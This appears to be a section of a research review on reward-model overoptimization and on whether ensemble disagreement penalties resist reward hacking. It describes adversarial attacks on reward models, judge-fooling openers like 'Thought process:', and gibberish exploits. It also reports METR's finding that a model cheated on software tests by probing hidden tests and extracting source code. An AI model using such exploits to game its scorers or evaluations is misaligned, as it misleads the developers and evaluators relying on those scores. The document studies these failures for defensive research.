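Call the reward model under attack the target and the other one the comparison model. If the target scores a response above the starting policy's average for that prompt, the attacking policy receives

R_target − λ · R_comparison

Any other response gets a far lower reward. The researchers scaled both models' scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ = 10, a response that the target scores at 1 and the comparison model scores at −4 gets a reward of 41. A response that the target scores at 3 and the comparison model scores at 2 gets −17, even though the target scores it higher than the first.

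The team, at Nvidia and the Georgia Institute of Technology, attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the attack response above another response but the judge ranked the two the other way around. The last column gives the result for a policy trained only to maximize the target's score, for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance.

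| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Ordinary overoptimized policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Four annotators judged 50 samples per method, so the 83 and 79 percent figures have standard errors of 5 to 6 points. The attacks also exposed a different weakness in each model. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to responses without punctuation.

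The 24 percent from Llama 405B is odd. Bukharin and colleagues warn that language-model judges may also be vulnerable to the attacks, and here the judge and the target both belong to the Llama family. If that explains the figure, some of these attacks exploited errors that related models share but the comparison model didn't make.

Ordinary overoptimization produced far fewer failures than Adv-RM. A synthetic version of the experiment used a gold reward model as the judge and a stricter test. A response counted as a failure only if the target reward model scored it above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On held-out prompts, Adv-RM produced such failures every time, taking the best of four attempts, while the overoptimized policy produced them 1.3 percent of the time. The overoptimized policy often wrote good responses with small quirks,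 such as too much formatting.

One likely reason is that ordinary training can reinforce only what the policy already sometimes produces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a run against a language-model judge that served as a positive control for known exploits. A policy with no prior training on those exploits produced them 5 times in 76,800 samples and never adopted them. The main runs started from policies that had already learned to use particular exploits in 1 or 2 percent of their responses. A reward model may therefore have many serious errors that an ordinary training run never exposes, so a run that goes well is weak evidence that they don't exist.

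### Why the attack steers away from shared errors

Write each score as before, as the sum of quality q, shared error c and an error u specific to that model. The attacker's reward is then

(q + c + u_target) − λ(q + c + u_comparison) = u_target − λ · u_comparison − (λ − 1)(q + c)

With λ = 1, quality and shared error cancel out, so the attacker looks for any response on which the two models differ, including good responses that the comparison model underrates. With λ = 10, the attacker loses nine points for every point of quality, which drives it towards poor responses, but it also loses nine points for every point by which both models overrate a response.

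The experiments agree with the algebra on quality. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, the attack success rate under the strict test on training prompts fell from 93 to 16 percent. Large disagreement between reward models therefore doesn't by itself show that a response is bad. When they dropped the requirement that the target model score the response above average, no attack succeeded. They also discarded attacks that produced only ordinary disagreement, and without that filter the success rate was 73 percent.

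Bukharin and colleagues concede that Adv-RM may miss bad responses that all the reward models rate highly. The formula suggests that Adv-RM steers away from such responses, since it penalizes the attacker for approaching them. The high success rates show that errors specific to one model are common, even in very large models, but they are not evidence of how many errors the models share.

### Disagreement on ordinary and on attack responses

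A smaller analysis in the same paper matters most for uncertainty penalties. The researchers trained two reward models on labels from a gold model, changing only the random seed, and compared their disagreement with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary samples from the starting policy and −0.70 on responses from the attacking policy. Disagreement therefore accounted for about half of the variation in quality among the attack responses and almost none among the ordinary ones. The target's scores were similar for both sets, so they could not be used to detect the attack.

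It is not entirely clear which measure the researchers correlated with gold scores, because they use one symbol both for the plain spread of the two scores and for the weighted difference that the attacker maximizes. The ambiguity hardly matters for attack responses, where the target's score is high and the comparison model's is low. Both measures rise there mostly because the comparison model's score falls, so the −0.70 correlation largely reflects how well that model detects bad responses that the target overrates. On ordinary responses, the two measures are very different. The weighted difference would consist mostly of the comparison model's score, so a correlation of −0.05 would mean that a model trained on gold labels had learned almost nothing about gold scores. The researchers therefore more plausibly used the plain spread.

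Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing disagreement directly during policy training is not ideal, since it may just add noise on ordinary responses. The correlation doesn't fully support that conclusion. When some scores are noisier than others, a penalty can improve the choice of response even if the amount of noise is unrelated to quality, in which case disagreement is also uncorrelated with quality. A penalty helps only if disagreement indicates quality among responses with the same high score, which a correlation across all responses doesn't measure. Disagreement between two models that differ only in their random seed may also be less informative than disagreement between a more diverse pair.

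The −0.70 shows that an ensemble can expose an attack on only one of its members. Averaging alone is enough to counter many of these attacks. If the target scores a response at 1 and the comparison model scores it at −4, their mean is −1.5, which is below that of an average response. The penalty matters when the target's score is extreme enough to keep the mean high despite the comparison model's low score.

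An error found by an optimizer can be easier for an ensemble to detect than a chance error if it is specific to one member, so it is too simple to say that ensembles handle noise but not adversaries. But the attacker in this experiment was rewarded when the comparison model gave its response a low score, whereas a policy trained against an ensemble is rewarded when every member gives a high score. The correlation of −0.70 was measured on responses optimized for disagreement, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for the responses of such a policy.

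### Attackers who know about the whole ensemble

Image-recognition researchers had already studied the second kind of attacker. An adversarial example is an image with changes, usually too small to notice, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combined defences, assuming the attacker knew everything about them.

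Two of the defences relied on disagreement. One used a general classifier together with specialists for subsets of the classes, and treated an image as suspicious if they disagreed. When He and colleagues optimized against all of them at once, they found, for every handwritten digit they tried, an altered version that the general classifier and all the relevant specialists assigned to the same wrong class. The changes had to be 81 percent larger than for a single classifier but were still small.

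The other defence compared a classifier's predictions for an image with its predictions for simplified versions of the same image. On small colour photographs, the attack images produced less disagreement on average than the unaltered photographs, so a penalty on disagreement would have favoured the attacks.

The third defence combined three detectors from different teams and rejected an image if any one of them flagged it, much as WCO uses the lowest reward estimate in the ensemble. Fooling all three required changes 60 percent larger than with no defence, but the changes remained imperceptible. Warren He and colleagues suspected that the attacks succeeded because adversarial examples built against one model often fool another, which Nicolas Papernot and others had reported for classifiers in 2016. Among the three detectors, examples built against one fooled another between 18 and 96 percent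 of the time, depending on the pair and the direction. Images built against the detector of Gong and colleagues fooled that of Feinman and colleagues 96 percent of the time, while the reverse happened 21 percent of the time.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* examined only small combinations of defences. *ATHENA* (2020) later argued that two or three weak defences rarely cover every kind of attack, but that many diverse ones can complement each other. The comparison with reward models is also loose. The attackers in *Adversarial Example Defenses* could calculate how each small change to an image would affect every member of the ensemble, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning receives only the score and has to find exploits by trial and error.

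### Whether an attack on one model fools another

An ensemble is harder to fool if attacks on one reward model rarely transfer to others. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer for the attacks involving Skywork's model and none between the two Nemotron models. Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. The attacks on Skywork's model and on the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron were rewarded for scoring badly on a comparison model, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, so we should expect them not to fool it. The attack on the 70-billion-parameter model used an in-house comparison model, so its failure to transfer to the larger Nemotron is better evidence.

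*Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to raise a single reward model's score, with no comparison model, and the policies learned to produce gibberish. One target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. It gave the gibberish 33.6 points on average and GPT-5's answers 17.5, and it scored the gibberish higher in 98 percent of cases. A Qwen3-based reward model from the same series gave the gibberish 16.9 on average and GPT-5's answers 8.1. Random tokens scored below zero on both models, so the high scores depended on particular patterns the policies had found.

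The experiment skipped the usual step of giving the reward model the response as ordinary text, and normal training may never reach such inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy against each reward model but do not report testing whether the gibberish that fooled one model also fooled the other. One policy produced fragments of several languages and code, while the other produced mostly reserved symbols. This difference would fit errors specific to each reward model, but the policies also had different vocabularies. It is unknown whether an ensemble would have detected the gibberish.

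Some exploits do transfer widely. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on reasoning problems, using the language model Qwen2.5-72B to judge whether each answer matched a reference solution. The policy collapsed into writing empty openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted. They then gave such openers to other judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer in two sets of questions.

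| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR | NaturalReasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 73.8% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-o1 | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 2.3% |

The opener worked better on both Llama models than on the judge the policy had trained against, while the smaller Qwen model mostly rejected it. Model family was therefore a poor predictor of whether the opener would transfer. A panel of the large Qwen model and the two Llama models would often have approved the opener unanimously, but adding Claude would have let WCO reject it nearly every time. Zhao and colleagues also tried majority voting, which was not a reliable defence and could increase the error. These judges answer yes or no, though, and reward models that produce a numerical score may behave differently.

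Transfer can also depend on what the judge is rating. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for phrases that raised the ratings of a small model, FlanT5-xl, and then appended them to texts rated by Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5. The phrases worked on all of these judges when they rated the continuity of a conversation. They worked less well on the stronger models when rating overall quality, and results on summaries were mixed.

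Two further results suggest that using different models is not enough, though neither directly tests whether exploits transfer between models. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 response pairs covering 13 kinds of reward hacking, and reports severe failures on particular kinds across eight reward models. Models can fail on the same kind of exploit without failing on the same responses, so this is only weak evidence of shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was trained on the plain average of judgments from four language models from different developers. Its accuracy on school-level maths problems improved at first and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The policy may have raised the average by exploiting only some of the four models, one of which was the policy itself.

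### Retraining on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues also used their attacks to repair the reward model. They paired each attack response with an above-average response from the starting policy, labelled the attack response as worse, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data. Then they trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

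No person checks these labels, so some may be wrong. Human judges confirmed only 83 and 79 percent of the attacks on the two Nemotron models, although those models were larger than the 8-billion-parameter models that were retrained.

With human preference data, policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the ordinary way. In the synthetic setting, the best gold score rose only a little, and the main benefit was that scores held up as training continued. The researchers also trained policies against the mean of an ensemble and against the mean minus a tuned multiple of the standard deviation. Adv-RM did at least as well as both ensemble methods with gold labels, and its training was the most stable with human data. The researchers plot the results for both ensemble methods but don't discuss whether the penalized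 one beat the mean.

Adv-RM with two rounds took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training of a reward model and a policy, because each round adds as much compute as an ordinary run. By the same figures, training five reward models instead of one would bring the ordinary total to about 350 GPU-hours, not counting the extra compute for scoring every response five times.

Unlike a penalty, retraining uses the comparison model's disagreement as training data. The repaired model can then give similar responses low scores on its own. Retraining cannot correct errors that both models share, because those errors produce no disagreement.

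The attack's failure after two rounds also does not show that few member-specific errors remained. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, note that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their repaired models against standard attacks from other research. In Tamber and colleagues' own experiments, which included reward models, training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. For example, resistance to swapped words did not protect a model against inserted irrelevant sentences. Combining several kinds of training worked better and also reduced reward hacking when they trained policies. They also found that a model can look robust only because the attacker has too few attempts. Their own attacks on the wording of a response could run for 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates in each.

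## Whether penalties hold as policies grow more capable

A developer can strengthen optimization against an ensemble by drawing more candidates from the same policy, training the policy harder against the same score, or starting with a more capable policy. Drawing more candidates makes a rare exploit more likely to appear, while training makes the policy produce it more often. A more capable policy may produce exploits that a weaker one never would, but it also writes better honest answers.

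### How long a penalty delays failure

In the earlier five-member example, the mean ranked both kinds of exploit above an honest response, while UWO and WCO overrated only the exploit that worked on all five members. Suppose that 1 percent of a policy's responses exploit one member, 0.01 percent exploit all five, and the rest are honest. Best-of-n then fails whenever the draws include an exploit that the scoring rule overrates. For an exploit of frequency p, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

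| | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit of one member, p = 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Exploit of all five, p = 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 71% |

The first row is roughly the failure rate of the mean, and the second that of UWO and WCO. With 100 draws, the penalty prevents nearly all failures. With 12,500 draws, the most that Coste and colleagues used, it fails in most searches. The mean fails half the time at about 69 draws and the penalized score at about 6,900, so the penalty delays failure by a factor of about 100, the ratio of the two frequencies.

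Training changes how often the policy produces each response. UWO with a coefficient of 0.5 gave the shared exploit 2 points and the honest response 0.98, so at the optimum for a KL penalty of strength λ, training multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(1.02/λ). With λ = 0.22, this factor is about 100, and the exploit's frequency rises from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. A search of 100 draws then fails 63 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. The policy has moved only about 0.05 nats from its starting point, so the KL divergence is almost no help in detecting the change. With λ = 0.1, the shared exploit makes up 73 percent of all responses.

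An uncertainty penalty therefore delays exploitation much less in training than in best-of-n. Under the mean, one member's exploit reaches half of the responses when λ falls to 0.22, and under UWO, the shared exploit does so when λ falls to 0.11. The shared exploit was initially a hundred times rarer, but that rarity lets the developer weaken the KL penalty only by about half, because training multiplies an exploit's frequency, while extra draws in best-of-n only add chances to find it.

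Real training may be slower, because a policy learns only from the responses it samples. In the control run described earlier, the policy never adopted exploits about as rare as the shared one here.

### A bound on the selected error

Afrin and Shihab prove that drawing more candidates increases the selected response's error only slowly if errors are light-tailed. Let z be the error of the ensemble mean on a response, leaving out any constant that applies to every response to the prompt. The theorem requires that z average zero and that, for some v and every number t,

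E[exp(tz)] ≤ exp(t²v/2)

This holds with equality for a normal distribution with variance v, so the condition limits the tails to be no heavier than normal ones. The selected response's error can't exceed the largest error among the n candidates. The exponential of the largest error is in turn at most the sum of all n exponentials, so for positive t

t · E[max z] ≤ log E[exp(t · max z)] ≤ log n + t²v/2

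Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2 log n / v), which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives

E[selected error] ≤ √(2v log n)

Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates doubles log n, so the bound rises by only 41 percent. The correlation between members matters more over this range. Take five members with normal errors of variance 1:

| | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, v = 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
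| Error correlation 0.65, v = 0.72 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The correlated ensemble has a higher bound at 100 candidates than the independent one at 12,500.

Afrin and Shihab also show that, on average, the selected response's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the bound. This second guarantee was loose in their simulations with normal errors, where the average shortfall never exceeded 12 percent of its limit, while the selected error reached 56 percent of its own limit.

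The square-root bound applies to the ensemble mean and to other fixed weightings of the members. It doesn't cover WCO or UWO, which are not weighted averages. Another of their theorems covers any scoring rule chosen in advance if the errors lie within a known range, but its bound has an extra term that grows with log n itself. This bound was too loose to be useful on their maths problems.

Using the measured variance of the errors as v is also risky. Suppose the shared exploit is the ensemble's only error, adding 2 points to 0.01 percent of responses. The variance is 0.0004, which would give a bound of 0.09 for 12,500 candidates. But a search of that size contains the exploit 71 percent of the time, so the expected error is 1.4. The tail condition requires a v of about 0.22, more than 500 times the variance, which raises the bound to 2.0, as large as the error itself. Afrin and Shihab warn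 that a variance estimate can be severely optimistic for this kind of reason.

The bound can still hold when each new candidate depends on the results so far, but only if the errors stay calibrated. This means that, given all earlier results, the next candidate's error must average zero and have tails within the limit set by v. A policy trained against the ensemble can break this condition because training favours responses that the ensemble overrates. In the example with λ = 0.1, 73 percent of responses have an error of 2 points, so the average error is about 1.5. For a single draw, log n is zero, so the formula would wrongly put the expected error at no more than zero. Afrin and Shihab say that their result does not cover repeated policy training, in which calibration can fail.

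### Larger policies against the same reward

In the first experiment on policy size, Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model, then repeated the comparison with a reward model of 3 billion. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although the researchers had thought a larger policy might overoptimize substantially faster. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. One possible explanation they give is that this kind of training only reweights what the initial policy already produces, so extra size just makes the policy a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from. They compared only two sizes and caution that other trends may exist.

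Earlier the same year, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that more capable agents often exploit a flawed reward more (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022). They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, managing blood glucose and playing an Atari game. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. In four of those cases it fell abruptly, at what they call a phase transition.

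In one traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all cars and the true goal was a short commute. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway, slightly slowing the cars already there. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast but stranded the passengers in the stopped cars. But in an Atari task that rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks steered better, survived longer and typically also earned more of the true reward.

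Abrupt changes like these would make it unsafe to assume an uncertainty penalty that works on a small policy will also work on a large one. The experiments used no ensembles, but if every member of an ensemble scored average speed in the traffic task, all of them would rate the stopped cars highly, and a disagreement penalty would have nothing to penalize. If one member scored commute time instead, WCO could withhold the reward. These agents were not language models, and their rewards were hand-written formulas, so the thresholds may not carry over to learned reward models.

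More recent evidence on language models is mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. The reward came from a 4-billion-parameter language model that picked the better of two stories, and a 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard. When the smaller judge answered immediately, gold ratings rose with policy size across the whole range tested.

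When the judge reasoned before answering, the largest policy again reached the highest peak, but it got there after about 130 training steps and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about 320 steps, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at about 460. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they note that the curves don't establish the cause. The judge and the gold standard also came from the same model family, so the gold ratings could miss errors the two shared.

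In one run, when the policy's gold rating was highest, 94 percent of the sampled stories began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect this repetition across prompts, and an ensemble of such judges couldn't either, with or without a penalty.

Neither these studies nor the earlier ensemble experiments trained policies of several sizes against one fixed, penalized ensemble, so none of them directly tests whether a penalty holds as the policy grows more capable.

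Gao and colleagues excluded adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak for it, which can no longer be assumed of newer models. In June, the AI evaluation organization METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but it considers neither figure robust. It also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. A policy that can work out what its scorer rewards doesn't need to find an exploit by chance, and a preference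 shared by all ensemble members may be the easiest to guess. METR's tasks did not use reward-model ensembles, however, so its findings don't show how well an ensemble would work against such a policy.

### A study in which conservatism seemed to backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 14 billion parameters, ten times as many as Coste and colleagues used, against an ensemble. The title of their paper, *Pessimism's Paradox*, suggests that caution makes reward hacking worse. Before using the ensemble, they trained the policy by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They tried values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 for β, the coefficient that controls how strongly DPO holds the policy to its starting point.

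They then trained each of the three policies on school-level maths problems. The reward was the plain mean of three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each, and true performance was the share of correct answers. To measure the damage from reward hacking, they divided reward and accuracy by their starting values and added up the amounts by which the scaled reward exceeded the scaled accuracy. The totals rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

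The conservatism in this experiment comes from the DPO coefficient, β, rather than an ensemble penalty. Sahoo and colleagues measured disagreement between the reward models but never subtracted it from the reward. Average disagreement was higher at higher β, and they argue that the policies exploited it. If they are right, a disagreement penalty would be worth trying.

Even the finding about β is weak. Three results would fall in rising order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance level of below 0.05 is unjustified. The same β set the strength of a penalty on drift during the later training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages. The reward lagged behind accuracy for most of the training, and the damage measure ignores those periods. In the run with the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million, probably because the first batch contained no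 correct answers and the calculation divided by almost zero.

The measurements don't support the proposed explanation that a high β makes a policy's responses less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data. The three policies' outputs had nearly identical entropy, a measure of variety, before the later training, and the high-β policy's responses were the closest to the training data. Sahoo and colleagues' proof also shows that entropy rises with β, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support.

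### Whether penalties only shift exploitation

The main argument against relying on disagreement penalties is that they only change which errors a policy exploits. A penalty removes the reward for responses that only some members overrate, so the policy can raise its score only by improving or by exploiting errors that all members share. A strong enough optimizer will eventually find the shared errors, and the ensemble's scores can't reveal them. The penalty also removes a warning sign, because without it, a policy that exploited one member at a time would make the members disagree more.

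Several results fit this argument. Longer summaries and missing numbers persisted even with Eisenstein and colleagues' most diverse ensembles. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, policies overoptimized even against WCO without a KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction for one known exploit, excessive length, changed how the win rate varied with KL divergence but did not relieve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

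*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, unless specifying the proxy reward takes an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it will do worse than one that ignores it. A penalized ensemble score is still a proxy, so this result would apply to it if the theorem's assumptions hold. But the paper also proves that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can benefit from a suitable proxy. These results don't establish which case applies to any particular language model.

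The word "only" is stronger than the experiments support. Penalties improved on the plain mean when gold models supplied the labels, but not reliably when humans did.

Defenders of penalties can reply that shared exploits may be rare, or harder to find than good answers. Suppose a policy learns to write responses that deserve 2.5 points before it discovers the shared exploit worth 2. The exploit then scores lower than those responses, so further training makes it rarer. A more capable policy is more likely to improve in this way. There is also some evidence that smaller models rely more on crude features, since they exaggerated length more than larger models did in the same study of direct alignment algorithms. But these methods use one network as both policy and implicit reward model, so the larger models may simply have learned a better reward.

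This reply works best for strange exploits, such as gibberish, which a second reward model often detects anyway, as the Adv-RM attacks showed. It works poorly for biases learned from human labels, because any policy can write a list or a longer summary. For such biases, the frequencies in the earlier calculation could be reversed, with 1 percent of responses exploiting all five members and 0.01 percent exploiting only one. Best-of-100 would then fail about 63 percent of the time with or without the penalty.

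Another reply is that reward models improve along with policies. Gao and colleagues estimated what a developer gains by collecting new labels and training a new reward model at intervals. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, their reinforcement-learning curve becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and β is the curve's own coefficient. Retraining adds βd log k to the gold score. It reduces the part of the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart but leaves the regressional part unchanged. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the stages' distances sum to d. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become too short.

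Keeping up through data alone could be very expensive. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a law in which the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, D)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and D is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Once D exceeds log M, up to constant factors, more optimization brings nothing without more data. Making use of twice the divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million, and quality then rises by only about 41 percent. The law closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled data for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

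Larger reward models also help, but higher accuracy on tests does not always produce a better policy. Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. Yet a partly trained judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent. More capable models also tend to share more of their errors, as the frontier judges did. Better reward models may therefore reduce the total error but also reduce the share of it that a disagreement penalty can detect. The benefit of larger reward models is thus a stronger argument for improving reward models than for penalizing their disagreement.

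Delaying overoptimization may be enough in practice, because a training run ends after a planned number of steps and the penalty only has to prevent overoptimization until then. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, gold scores held up for 10,000 steps with a penalty and a small KL term. The case is stronger for best-of-n, because the developer sets the number of candidates and the policy doesn't learn from the scores.

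However, a developer who relies on a delay has to know roughly how long it will last. The ensemble's score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall, and its members may still agree. The developer also can't safely take the stopping point from a smaller policy, since with the same reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' largest policy peaked in less than half as many steps as the next largest. To choose when to stop, the developer therefore has to check samples from the actual run against something outside the ensemble, such as human judgments or answers that a program can verify.

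## Penalties that do not rely on disagreement

Changing the rule that combines an ensemble's scores doesn't help against errors that every member shares. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution over a response's possible rewards and derive a general pessimistic score:

−λ · log E[exp(−r/λ)]

where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. The mean, WCO and UWO are all limits or approximations of this formula. It approaches the mean when λ is large and the minimum when λ is small, and in between it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. It too leaves a score unchanged when all members agree, so reaching a shared error requires a different source of uncertainty.

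Researchers have tried two penalties that do not rely on disagreement, both of which work with a single reward model. One is based on how much a response differs from the reward model's training data, and the other on how rarely the starting policy would have written it.

### Distance from the training data

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, introduced a method called AdvPO. It uses the structure of a typical reward model, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the features f, and then multiplies them by learned weights w and adds up the results:

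r = w · f

The researchers assume that pretraining makes the features broadly reliable and that the errors lie mainly in the weights, which depend entirely on the preference data. To measure how well the data pin down the weights, they add up the features of both responses in every training pair in a matrix

M = ρI + Σ f fᵀ

where ρ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible. The uncertainty of a new response is then

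U = b · √(fᵀ M⁻¹ f)

With only one feature, this is b|f|/√M, where M is roughly the sum of that feature's squared values in the training data. The uncertainty is therefore low for features that are common in the data and high for features that are rare there or have much larger values than usual.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the true reward differs from the estimate by at most U plus a constant, with high probability. The factor b depends on the data and the required probability, but in practice they tuned it.

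Another weakness of the matrix, which matters for shared errors, is that it counts responses individually, whereas a comparison provides information only about features on which the two responses differ. If both responses in every pair were long, long responses would count as familiar under M even though the comparisons provided no information about the value of length.

### The worst reward for the policy as a whole

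The same matrix defines a confidence region, which contains all weights w′ for which

(w′ − w)ᵀ M (w′ − w) ≤ b²

The region is narrow in directions where the data are plentiful and wide where they are sparse. AdvPO trains the policy against whichever weights in the region are worst for it. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of some reference responses, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. The worst case then has a closed form:

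w · g − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

This penalty is applied in addition to the usual KL penalty. For an individual response, it subtracts a multiple of fᵀM⁻¹g from the score. A response loses reward if it pushes the policy further in the uncertain direction the policy has already drifted, and gains reward if it pulls the policy back.

Unlike AdvPO, a per-response penalty does not account for errors that cancel across responses. Suppose there are no reference responses, and half of a policy's responses have a value of +3 on a poorly understood feature while the other half have −3. A per-response penalty lowers the score of every response, but AdvPO subtracts nothing because the average value is zero. If the weight on that feature is too high, half the responses are overrated and half are underrated by the same amount, so the policy's average reward is still correct. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's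 penalty is never larger than the average of the per-response penalties. However, AdvPO protects only the average, so individual responses can still be badly overrated.

### What the AdvPO experiments compare

The researchers first used a gold model with 13 billion parameters, and a proxy and a policy with 7 billion parameters each. They reversed 30 percent of the labels and used no KL penalty. Ordinary PPO overoptimized on both the assistant task and the Reddit summarization task, while AdvPO kept the gold score high.

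They also compared feature distance with disagreement as a warning sign. The published version, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, gives the correlation between each measure and the gap between proxy and gold scores during PPO:

| Measure of uncertainty | Assistant | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance, one 7B model | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Disagreement, three 7B models | 0.98 | 0.91 |
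| Disagreement, three 3B models | 0.79 | −0.59 |

These correlations are far higher than Gleave and Irving's best result of 0.36, but they probably measure something different. Gleave and Irving ranked individual pairs, whereas these figures appear to track averages over training, during which both the gap and the uncertainty tend to grow. A measure can show that a policy has drifted without identifying which responses are overrated.

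For a more realistic test, the researchers trained reward models on human preferences. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' answers twice, with the order switched, and three people decided the cases in which its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the first method in each row:

| Comparison | Assistant, 200 prompts | Summaries, 100 prompts |
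|---|---|---|
| Feature penalty on each response vs ordinary PPO | 33.5 – 27.0 | 50 – 30 |
| Feature penalty on each response vs UWO with three 3B models | 39.5 – 31.0 | 64 – 26 |
| AdvPO vs UWO with three 7B models | 29.3 – 21.9 | 60 – 33 |
| AdvPO vs PPO with reference responses | 35.5 – 25.0 | 55 – 39 |
| AdvPO vs AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 – 30.5 | 74 – 17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but much of its advantage on summaries came from the reference responses, which gave it information about good answers that ordinary PPO and UWO did not have. When PPO had the same references, AdvPO led by less than two standard errors on each task. The table also can't show whether penalizing the average works better than penalizing each response, because it doesn't compare the two without references.

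The second row is the cleanest comparison between feature distance and disagreement, because neither method used references. Feature distance did clearly better on summaries, though its reward model had 7 billion parameters while each ensemble member had only 3 billion. For the same total size, one large model with a distance penalty may work better than three small ones.

### Limiting how far selection can amplify a response

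Instead of measuring distance from the preference data, a penalty can measure distance from the starting policy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does this with features, using a formula much like AdvPO's. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the probabilities of the responses themselves. Their central quantity is coverage:

C = E[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

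where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy after selection or training, and the average is over the responses of π. If π only writes what π₀ commonly writes, C is close to 1. It is large if π concentrates on responses that were rare.

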